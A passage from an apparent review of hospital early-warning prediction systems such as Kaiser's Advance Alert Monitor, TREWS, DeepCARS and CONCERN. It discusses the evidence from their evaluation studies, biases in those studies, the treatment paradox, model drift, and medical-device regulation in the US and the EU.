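| TREWS (Johns Hopkins) | The patient's doctors and nurses | Record whether the patient has sepsis | Alerts answered quickly compared with other alerts |
| DeepCARS (South Korea) | Ward staff, and the rapid response team if there is one | Consider reassessing the patient | Answered compared with unanswered alerts; before compared with after |
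| CONCERN (north-eastern United States) | All nurses and prescribers on the unit | Nothing specific | Randomized trial of 74 hospital units |

All four reported fewer deaths, but only CONCERN has results from a randomized trial.

### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

The Advance Alert Monitor is a logistic regression. Every hour, it estimates a ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours, using vital signs, laboratory results, existing illnesses and other data from the patient's record. A risk of 8% or more triggers an alert. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) reports that this threshold catches 49% of deteriorations and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

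Kaiser sends the alerts to specially trained nurses who work remotely, and does not show the scores to hospital staff, to prevent alert fatigue. The remote nurses review the patient's chart and contact a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The doctor can start treatment, arrange a move to intensive care or ask for a palliative care consultation. The remote nurses then check that staff follow the procedure. The rapid response nurses are available around the clock and have no regular patients, so they can answer an alert without leaving another patient.

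After a pilot at two hospitals, Kaiser introduced the programme at its other 19 between August 2016 and February 2019. The researchers also calculated scores for patients treated before the programme reached their hospital, so they could compare everyone who triggered an alert with everyone who would have triggered one if the programme had been running.

With the programme, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% without it. After adjustment for illness, hospital and trends over time, the risk of death was 16% lower (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). The researchers estimated the difference at 3.8 percentage points, or one death avoided for every 26 patients with an alert. Patients with an alert also went home sooner under the programme and were less likely to enter intensive care. Mortality among patients who never reached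 the alert threshold did not change significantly, so there was no sign that the extra attention to flagged patients led to more deaths among the others.

Most of the comparison patients were treated earlier, so the result depends on how well the adjustment separated the programme's effect from those of other improvements. Unadjusted mortality fell at all 19 hospitals, so a few sites probably did not produce the whole effect. The analysis may slightly favour the programme, because the researchers counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors. If follow-up stopped when the study did, some deaths after alerts in the final month would be missing, and by then every hospital was using the programme. About one in 15 of the programme's patients had an alert that late, so the missing deaths could explain only a small part of the 16% reduction.

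It is less clear why mortality fell. The researchers looked for changes in vital-sign checks, treatments and decisions about resuscitation, and found no clinically significant differences. They could not rule out a general change in hospital culture. Kaiser had introduced the model together with new procedures, training and dedicated nurses, and the study could not separate the model's effect from theirs. Escobar also cites a smaller randomized trial by Kollef and colleagues, in which alerts shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths or intensive care admissions.

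Kaiser spread the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals. A single hospital might not be able to afford the same arrangement.

### TREWS: clinicians record a verdict on each alert

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, warns of sepsis. Its alerts appear in the patient's record, where doctors and nurses enter their own assessment. At one hospital, TREWS replaced a rule-based alert. A doctor called the earlier alert "irritating" because it kept prompting staff to reorder a lactate test even after they had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

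Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) report in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and did so within three hours for 73%. The researchers say most comparable systems either get responses to only 6% to 45% of alerts or need dedicated staff.

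Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. They had already seen the alert when they made this judgement, so the figure is not an independent measure of accuracy, and it would be too high if some of them agreed too readily. The 89% measures how often clinicians completed an evaluation, not how often they changed the patient's treatment.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, describes a study of TREWS by Adams and colleagues that covered more than 590,000 encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. The review cites this as evidence that TREWS can improve outcomes. But clinicians chose which alerts to answer, and the factors behind those choices may also have affected which patients survived.

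### Why answering an alert can look effective when it is not

Suppose 1,000 patients trigger an alert, half during the day and half at night. The night patients are sicker, and 10% of them die, compared with 4% of the day patients. Staff answer 80% of daytime alerts but 20% of night alerts, when fewer people are on duty. Suppose also that answering an alert does not affect survival.

| | Alert answered | Alert not answered |
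|---|---|---|
| Day patients | 16 of 400 die (4%) | 4 of 100 die (4%) |
| Night patients | 10 of 100 die (10%) | 40 of 400 die (10%) |
| All patients | 26 of 500 die (5.2%) | 44 of 500 die (8.8%) |

Mortality is 41% lower among patients whose alerts staff answered, although the answers did nothing. The answered group simply contains more day patients.

Researchers could remove this bias by analysing day and night patients separately, but they can adjust only for differences that somebody recorded. A doctor may respond quickly to a patient with textbook signs of sepsis, who is also easier to treat, and slowly to one whose other illnesses could explain the same readings. The bias can also make answering alerts seem harmful, if staff respond mainly to patients who look close to death.

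Timing can create a similar bias. A patient who dies an hour after the alert, before anyone has responded, is counted in the unanswered group. Patients can enter the answered group only if they live long enough to get a response.

Kaiser's study avoided both problems because it counted every patient who reached the threshold, whatever staff did next.

### DeepCARS: four vital signs and two studies from 2026

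DeepCARS is a deep learning system sold by VUNO, a South Korean company. It uses heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature to produce a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of cardiac arrest in the next 24 hours. It needs no laboratory results, so it can update whenever a nurse records vital signs.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,906 admissions with an alert at Inha University Hospital. They grouped the admissions by whether staff responded, meaning that they reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours of the first alert. Cardiac arrest followed in 15 of the 1,409 admissions with a response (1.06%) and 31 of the 1,497 without one (2.07%). In-hospital mortality was 1.70% with a response and 2.74% without one. Both differences remained statistically significant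 after adjustment.

This is the kind of comparison described in the invented example, and the two groups did differ. Patients whose alerts went unanswered were older and had higher warning scores on admission. Many had arrived when the rapid response team, which worked from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, was off duty. But patients whose alerts were answered had slightly higher National Early Warning Scores at the time of the alert. The researchers adjusted for age, department and the score on admission, but had no data on patients' other illnesses. Their survival curves also start at the response for patients whose alerts were answered and at the alert for everyone else, so the curves omit the hours that the first group had to survive before staff acted.

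Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* by comparing all eligible admissions before and after three smaller hospitals introduced DeepCARS. None of the hospitals had a rapid response team. Its score appeared beside the patient's vital signs, and staff did not have to respond to it.

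| Outcome | Before (70,933 admissions) | After (93,828 admissions) | Adjusted rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest on a ward | 102 (0.14%) | 108 (0.12%) | 0.79 (0.65–0.96) |
| Death in hospital | 897 (1.26%) | 983 (1.05%) | 0.85 (0.79–0.90) |

The fall in deaths seems too large for the alerts to have caused all of it. A 15% reduction means about 170 fewer deaths than expected, but only 1,240 admissions in the later period had an alert. To account for the whole reduction, the alerts would have had to save one in seven flagged patients, compared with Kaiser's estimate of one in 26. Scores below the alert threshold may have helped some patients, but other changes at the hospitals probably contributed.

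One known change was the disruption of South Korean health care in 2024, which overlapped with almost all of the later period at one hospital. The main analysis did not adjust for calendar year. When the researchers matched patients from the same hospital and year, mortality was still lower with DeepCARS, but the difference in cardiac arrests was no longer statistically significant.

Arrests that ended in death or a poor neurological outcome were about as common after the change (85, or 9.1 per 10,000 admissions) as before it (63, or 8.9 per 10,000). The whole reduction was in arrests that patients survived with good brain function. The researchers suggest that DeepCARS may have prevented the more reversible cases. If so, preventing arrests would explain little of the fall in deaths.

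The study did not record whether staff acknowledged the alerts. Patients got critical care and stronger antibiotics somewhat sooner after an alert, but neither difference was statistically significant.

VUNO employees helped write both papers and were four of the nine authors on the three-hospital study. A randomized trial with stronger safeguards, described in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), has finished recruiting. Four hospitals began with usual care and switched to DeepCARS in random order between April 2025 and March 2026. The main analysis will include patients who cross the alert threshold whether or not staff respond. VUNO hosts the database, but its employees cannot see the outcome data until the database is final, and an independent statistician will do the analysis. The researchers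 expect results in 2027.

The trial may still be inconclusive. Its planners assumed that 6.7% of flagged patients would have a cardiac arrest under usual care, but the rate in the unanswered group at Inha was 2.07%. If arrests are that rare in the trial, it could easily miss a real benefit. The protocol also requires hospitals that have never used DeepCARS, yet one of the four is Inha, where Park and colleagues studied it in 2023.

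### CONCERN: a score based on what nurses do

Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs show it. The patient may look paler, seem slightly confused or take longer to recover after being turned in bed. A worried nurse tends to check the patient more often, and each check leaves a time stamp in the record. CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) uses these time stamps to predict whether the patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours.

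*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) gives two examples. A nurse might take vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires them every six, or withhold a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because a patient's heart rate, normally about 90, is now close to 60. Checks at unusual times, such as the middle of the night, also count. The words in nurses' notes add little information, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025).

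CONCERN therefore measures staff concern rather than the patient's physiology. It is designed to pick up nurses' suspicions and share them with the rest of the team, whereas doctors' suspicions can contaminate models such as eCARTv5 and circEWS. The score has little information to draw on if no nurse has noticed a problem, and it might be too low on a short-staffed ward where a worried nurse has no time for extra checks.

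The model uses boosted decision trees and updates its score every hour. It puts a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name in the list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. They can open the icon to see which factors produced the score. Hospitals did not change their rules for responding to deterioration, so the display was as passive as CoMET's.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomized 74 units in four hospitals to show or hide the icon for a year:

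| Outcome | Icon shown (33,024 stays) | Icon hidden (27,869 stays) | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |

Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. (The researchers describe the reduction in average stay as 11.2%, but their own ratio gives 8.6%.)

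NEJM Clinician calculates from the raw death rates that CONCERN would prevent one death for every 250 patients it covers. This estimate is slightly too favourable, because 12 of the 37 units with hidden icons were intensive care units, compared with 9 of the 37 with visible icons. The adjusted ratio, which accounts for intensive care, implies roughly one death prevented for every 300 patients.

The size of the benefit is less certain because the researchers followed each patient only to the first bad event. The table's death count therefore leaves out patients who had sepsis or moved to intensive care and died later, so extra transfers could have lowered it. By the adjusted ratios, the units with visible icons had about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers than expected. The extra transfers could explain the whole difference in deaths only if nearly all of those patients died.

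The trial also excluded patients who received an order for comfort care or against resuscitation before any of the measured events. If clinicians who saw a red icon discussed such orders earlier, more dying patients would have been excluded from the group with visible icons. Counting every death in each group, whatever came before it, would settle both questions.

The rise in transfers suggests that staff acted on the icons, although the researchers did not report what staff did after seeing one. Earlier intensive care is a plausible way to save lives. Liu, who reviewed the trial for JournalFeed, advises hospitals to expand their intensive care capacity before adopting CONCERN.

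Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* presents the trial as showing that CONCERN detects deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. That figure, 42 hours, comes from an earlier study, while the trial measured outcomes. The trial took place in the two health systems whose records the developers had used to build the model, so hospitals with different charting habits may get different results.

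Nurses might also chart differently once they know a computer is analysing their habits. The developers planned to update the model every three months for this reason, but decided after an interim check that it did not need updating.

### Trust without understanding

Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at a 285-bed hospital that used TREWS. None fully understood how it worked, and some wrongly thought it checked readings against fixed limits, but they still used it. They trusted it because they had watched it with many patients, heard colleagues recommend it, or read about how the developers tested it. They also valued being able to question the developers and have the alerts adjusted for their own patients.

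Clinicians wanted to confirm a warning at the bedside. At their request, the developers set TREWS to alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, which made the alerts easier to believe but gave staff less notice. When the researchers asked what would persuade them to act on a forecast made before symptoms appeared, clinicians mentioned trial evidence, or having dismissed an alert and later found that the patient had sepsis.

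TREWS could show which measurements had contributed most to a score, but clinicians had little time to look. Park and colleagues cite research in which clinicians found Shapley values unhelpful. These are a common type of explanation that divides a score among its inputs, for example by attributing some of the points to a fast pulse.

None of the four programmes tested whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong predictions, and clinicians' opinions of explanations do not show this. To test it, researchers would have to give clinicians some deliberately wrong predictions, explain only half of them, and compare how often clinicians rejected the explained and unexplained ones. In the CONCERN trial, everyone who could see the icon could also open the explanation, so the trial could not separate the explanation's effect from the icon's. An explanation could also do harm, since a list of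 abnormal readings may make a false alert more convincing.

The evidence of over-reliance is limited. One clinician told Henry and colleagues that many people would follow a tool's instructions "and stop assessing", and had seen this happen. Others feared that regulators would use such systems to standardise care and push doctors into giving patients treatment they did not need. In the small test of MDS-ICU, one clinician did worse on one outcome after seeing the model's probabilities.

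There is more evidence that staff ignore warnings. Escobar cites a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which nurses largely ignored an automated National Early Warning Score. The score generated too many alerts, and neither deaths nor intensive care admissions changed. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 article, reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. The article suggests that TREWS did better largely because nurses and intensive care doctors helped design it.

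The accuracy of the alerts may matter as much. Clinicians confirmed 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, but only 12% of the patients flagged by Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan had sepsis. Staff who dismiss most alerts from a model like Epic's may be using good judgement. A hospital can find out whether they are by checking what happened to the patients whose alerts they dismissed.

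## How learned prediction differs from earlier scoring

A nurse who doubts a National Early Warning Score can add up the points again, but nobody at the bedside can do that with TREWS or DeepCARS. Comparing how the systems were built, however, shows no neat division between old scores that people wrote and new ones that computers learned.

| System | Inputs | Who chose the features | Form | New score |
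|---|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE II | 12 measurements, age, chronic disease, diagnosis | Clinicians | Points, then logistic regression | Once, after the first day |
| NEWS2 | Vital signs, oxygen use, consciousness | Clinicians | Points | At each nurse's check |
| HeRO | Intervals between heartbeats | Researchers | Logistic regression | Hourly |
| CoMET (adults) | ECG, monitor readings, laboratory results, charted vital signs | Researchers | Statistical models | Every 15 minutes |
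| Hypotension Prediction Index | Arterial pressure wave | A computer, from a list the developers defined | Logistic regression | Continuously |
| circEWS | Intensive care record | A computer, from a list the researchers defined | Boosted trees | Every 5 minutes |
| MDS-ICU | One ECG and 801 features from the record | A neural network for the ECG, researchers for the rest | Neural networks | At each 12-lead ECG |
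| Taiwanese mortality alert | Raw 12-lead ECG | A neural network | Neural network | At each ECG |
| Swedish sudden-death model | Raw 12-lead ECG | A neural network | Neural network | At each ECG |
| Epic Sepsis Model, version 2 | Hospital record | Epic | Boosted trees | Every 15 minutes |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 31 measurements from the record | Epic | Ordinal logistic regression | Every 15 minutes |
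| Advance Alert Monitor | Hospital record | Researchers | Logistic regression | Hourly |
| DeepCARS | Four vital signs | VUNO chose the signs, a neural network the patterns | Neural network | At each set of vital signs |
| CONCERN | Timing and type of nurses' charting | Researchers | Boosted trees | Hourly |

The same systems also differ in who controls them, how much an outsider can check, and whether anyone has shown that patients benefit.

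| System | Owner or developer | What outsiders can inspect | Best evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE II | Academic group | Everything | No trial; built to compare units |
| NEWS2 | Royal College of Physicians | Everything | Before-and-after reports |
| HeRO | Medical Predictive Science Corporation | The three measures and the form of the equation | Randomized trial: 8.1% died against 10.2%, a secondary outcome |
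| CoMET | University of Virginia and AMP3D | General method | Randomized trial: no improvement |
| Hypotension Prediction Index | BD | Form of the model, but not its features or weights | Small trials: less time at low pressure; largest trial: no fewer complications |
| circEWS | Academic group | Method and much of the data | Stored records only |
| MDS-ICU | Academic group | Method and data | Stored records only |
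| Taiwanese mortality alert | National Defense Medical Center | General design | Randomized trial: 3.6% died against 4.3% |
| Swedish sudden-death model | Academic group | Code, but not the trained weights | Stored records only |
| Epic Sepsis Model, version 2 | Epic | Type of model | Tests of accuracy only |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Epic | Inputs and type of model | Before-and-after study: 18% lower odds of death |
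| Advance Alert Monitor | Kaiser Permanente | Inputs and type of model | Staggered introduction: 16% lower risk of death after an alert |
| DeepCARS | VUNO | Inputs and type of model | Before-and-after study; randomized trial due in 2027 |
| CONCERN | Academic group | Kinds of input and type of model | Randomized trial: 36% lower adjusted rate of death |

### Continuity or a break?

The case for continuity starts with the mathematics. APACHE II, HeRO, the Hypotension Prediction Index and Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor all use an equation of this form:

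ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = a + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + …

Here p is the predicted risk, each f is a feature of the patient's data, and each b is a weight fitted to past patients. The main feature in APACHE II is a total of points that clinicians set. HeRO has three features and the Hypotension Prediction Index has 23. On this view, the main changes since 1985 are that models use more inputs and computers collect them automatically. A hospital should then check how a new model was tested, on whom, and against what simpler alternative, as it would for any score.

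Reviews of prediction models in other parts of medicine also leave machine learning's advantage uncertain. The best known, by Christodoulou and colleagues in 2019, compared machine learning with logistic regression. According to *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction after percutaneous coronary intervention*, it found a difference in accuracy among studies at high risk of bias but none among those at low risk. This suggests that weak methods produced at least part of machine learning's apparent lead. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, a review of cancer models, describes the 2019 evidence for machine learning as inconclusive.

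Later reviews have found little to change this. The review that describes Christodoulou's result covered patients who had a catheter procedure to open narrowed heart arteries. Machine learning was marginally better at predicting major bleeding and a combined measure of heart complications, but every study was at high risk of bias and only one algorithm had completed external validation. In stroke care, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reports a mean AUROC of 0.83 for regression models (range 0.78 to 0.87) and 0.81 for machine learning (range 0.65 to 0.98). These averages come from different studies, so they don't show which method would predict better on the same patients. The wide range for machine learning is typical of flexible models fitted to small samples.

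Results for several systems in the table fit this view. The Hypotension Prediction Index did no better than the current blood pressure, and Epic's Deterioration Index did slightly worse than NEWS. circEWS did almost as well with far fewer inputs as it did with its full set.

Those who see a break can accept the equation and argue that the difference lies in where its features come from. HeRO's researchers defined each feature, f, before they fitted any weights. For the Hypotension Prediction Index, a computer searched through millions of combinations of features that people had defined. The Taiwanese and Swedish networks learn their features during training. The last layer of such a network often amounts to a logistic regression, but its inputs are quantities that nobody specified and that usually have no name.

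The Swedish model is the best evidence for this view. Its researchers discovered the slurred wave only by studying what the network had learned, and most of the features it uses have still not been described. Doctors who think a NEWS2 band is wrong can argue for moving it, but they cannot challenge a feature that no one has described. It is also hard to rule out that such a feature reflects the make of ECG machine or the clinic that used it.

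How well each view holds depends mainly on the data. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, a viewpoint from 2025, describes machine learning as clearly superior on images and text but inconsistent on tables of clinical values. A raw ECG is more like an image than a table. On charted data, the fairest comparison comes from Burkhart and colleagues, who tested several methods on the same hospital stays. Boosted trees beat logistic regression by only about 0.03 in average AUROC. eCARTv5's larger lead over NEWS reflects its 97 inputs as well as its trees, so it is weak evidence of what the method alone contributes.

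DeepCARS is a neural network, but all four of its inputs are also in NEWS2, so it falls between learned prediction and earlier scoring. Adding the raw ECG to MDS-ICU barely raised its average AUROC, which suggests that learned features may add less than expected.

The 2025 viewpoint argues that better data would improve clinical models more than greater complexity would. For example, a neural network trained on the same biased selection of readings as the Hypotension Prediction Index would have had the same fault.

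### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Hospital records show what happened to patients who received care. A model trained on them can therefore underestimate how much care a patient needs if similar patients did well because of good treatment. The standard example is a pneumonia study by Rich Caruana and colleagues.

The aim was to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could treat outside hospital. One candidate model learned simple rules from the records, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real because, as *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains, asthmatic patients received quick, aggressive treatment, which lowered their risk below that of the general population. But doctors who relied on the model might have kept these patients out of hospital,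 where they would have missed the treatment that made their risk low.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in that project, but the researchers considered them too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead. A network trained on the same records had probably learned the asthma pattern too, but not as a rule that anyone could read. It might also have learned similar patterns that no one had thought to look for.

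*Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) lists a history of chest pain, a history of heart disease and an obstructed airway as factors that also appeared to lower the risk. The model that produced these results draws a separate curve for each input, so people can inspect and correct each one. Sudden jumps at round numbers, such as a particular age, almost always reflected human decisions or policies. Caruana considers the uncorrected model good for a health insurer, which needs to know what will happen under usual care. A doctor deciding whether to give that care, however, needs to know what would happen without it.

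Point scores have some protection from this error, because no clinician would score a patient as safer for having asthma. They lose that protection when their weights are fitted to patient data. APACHE II's equation, for example, gives drug overdose a very low weight, but some of these patients presumably survive because a ventilator supports them until the drug wears off. The weight does no harm when a unit compares its expected and actual deaths, but it would be dangerous as a reason to refuse someone an intensive care bed.

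### When a correct warning counts as a false one

The treatment paradox arises after a model goes into use. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would have a cardiac arrest without extra care, and misses 10 others who have an arrest. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of the 40 arrests.

| | Alerts hidden from staff | Staff respond to alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 10 |
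| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |
| Arrests among patients not flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

The model has not changed, and the programme has prevented arrests in 30 people. But an analyst who saw only the second column would conclude that nine in ten alerts were false and that the model missed half of all arrests, and a poor model that helped nobody could produce the same figures.

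Retraining on these records can remove alerts that patients still need. The old model estimated the flagged patients' risk at 40%. Only 10 of the 100 went on to have an arrest, so a model fitted to the new records will estimate the risk for similar patients at 10%. If the hospital sends alerts for risks above 20%, these patients will no longer trigger one. Without the extra care, the arrest rate will return to 40 in every 100. The next round of retraining may then restore the alert, and the cycle can repeat. Pooling equal numbers of old and new records would give a risk of 25%, enough to keep the alert, but each further batch of treated patients would lower the estimate.

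The 10% is a correct forecast for people who get an alert and the care that follows. To decide who needs an alert, the model has to estimate the risk without that care. Developers can measure this risk by hiding a random share of alerts, as the HeRO and CoMET trials did, but this becomes hard to justify once staff believe the alerts save lives. Developers can instead keep training on records from before the alerts began, but those records grow older.

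NEWS has the same paradox. A hospital that sends a team whenever the score reaches 7 prevents some of the events that the score predicts, so NEWS looks less accurate there than it is. A new model that flags partly different patients may look better than it should in a comparison at that hospital, because nobody has yet acted on its alerts. But outcomes altered by treatment do not automatically change the points NEWS assigns, because a committee has to decide to change them.

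### Drift in old and new models

A model drifts when patients, treatments or record-keeping change and its predictions become less accurate. In APACHE II, drift appears mainly as poor calibration, and a hospital can often correct it by fitting two numbers to recent patients:

ln(new odds) = c + d × ln(old odds)

If better care has halved every patient's odds of death, the intercept c is −0.69 and the slope d is 1. Estimating c and d takes far fewer patients than refitting the whole model. NEWS2 gives no probability, so calibration doesn't apply to it, although a total of 7 may carry a different risk today than it did in 2017.

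Models that use the whole record can drift in more ways, because they depend on staff habits as well as on the patient's body. Suppose a hospital begins to test lactate in every emergency patient. The presence of a recent lactate result no longer suggests that a doctor was worried, but a model like eCARTv5 or circEWS may continue to treat it as a warning. Adjusting c and d would not fully correct this, because the error is in how the model uses one input. A change in charting rules could affect CONCERN in a similar way. Models that use only a raw ECG do not depend on these habits, though a new make of ECG machine could affect them.

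Change can also be abrupt, as it was for Michigan's sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived.

A hospital can check any model's output against its own patients' outcomes, although treatment may prevent the deterioration a model correctly predicted (the treatment paradox). With NEWS2, it can also see which scoring band caused an error. With a proprietary model, it usually has to ask the vendor. An improved version also does not automatically replace the old one. Many hospitals kept using Epic's first sepsis model for years after the second came out, much as Scotland's audit kept using APACHE II's American coefficients.

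### Device law in the United States

A NEWS2 chart on paper is not software, so American rules on medical software do not apply to it. For programs, a law from 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, sets four conditions. Software that supports clinical decisions falls outside the legal definition of a medical device only if it meets all of them:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as an ECG.
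- It displays or analyses ordinary medical information about a patient.
- It offers recommendations to a health professional and does not direct what to do.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these conditions. It is not legally binding, but its examples closely match several of the systems in the table. Software that analyses an ECG waveform, or even just five successive intervals between heartbeats, fails the first condition. HeRO analyses 12 hours of these intervals. Routine vital signs taken at separate visits generally do not count as a pattern, but hourly heart rate and oxygen readings do. Programs that use those hourly readings to alert staff to deterioration, or the patient's record to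 raise an alarm for sepsis, are devices.

The urgency of the decision matters as much as the inputs. The agency believes that a professional facing a time-critical decision has too little time to review the reasoning and is more likely to follow the computer uncritically. Publishing the formula would not solve that problem, so a program that calculates NEWS2 and pages a team at a score of 7 would also seem to be a device, even though any nurse could check the sum. Under the guidance, classification depends on the kind of data and the speed of the decision, and a learned model can fall into the same category as a hand-made score.

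The FDA regulates longer-term predictions less strictly. It does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, provided that a single answer is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it remains under full oversight. Officials added at a meeting for industry in March 2026, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that a 24-hour forecast is not always disqualifying and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device.

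This is looser than the 2022 guidance, which said that any risk score for a specific disease failed the third condition. The agency has deleted that statement, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* points out. But the FDA is lenient towards single answers only because it chooses not to enforce the law, and it can reverse that choice.

Software that counts as a medical device generally needs the FDA's permission before sale. eCARTv5 took the most common route, 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route does not normally require a trial showing that patients benefit. According to the clearance record reproduced by Innolitics, eCARTv5 may use monitor readings only after a health professional has confirmed them, and staff must not base treatment on its score alone.

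The rules for medical AI software are still changing. *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that the agency has placed such software in class II, its middle category of risk. Models that hospitals build themselves are harder to regulate. *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* (RAPS) reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate system for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

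### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates medical software under its device law, and the AI Act adds further duties. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. According to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, this definition covers the vast majority of medical devices that use AI. Makers of high-risk systems will have to meet requirements on training data, risk management, documentation, human oversight, logging and accuracy, and monitor their products after sale.

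These duties would probably not apply to a program that only adds up NEWS2 points, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that merely carry out rules written by people. Device law could still apply to it. The EU thus distinguishes learned models from hand-written rules in a way that the FDA's guidance does not.

As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. High-risk systems that are not part of regulated products have until 2 December 2027. The European Parliament says the duties were delayed so that technical standards and other support could be in place first.

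Device makers had lobbied to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. The July amendment did not grant this, but it allows the European Commission to limit duties that device law already imposes. A second bill, the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), could go further by making device law the main framework and applying the AI Act to medical devices only in limited part. Germany's TÜV-Verband, which represents testing companies, warned against such a change in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), though its members have a commercial interest in the EU's testing requirements. Parliament is due to vote on the revision of device law in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), so the duties could change again before they take effect.
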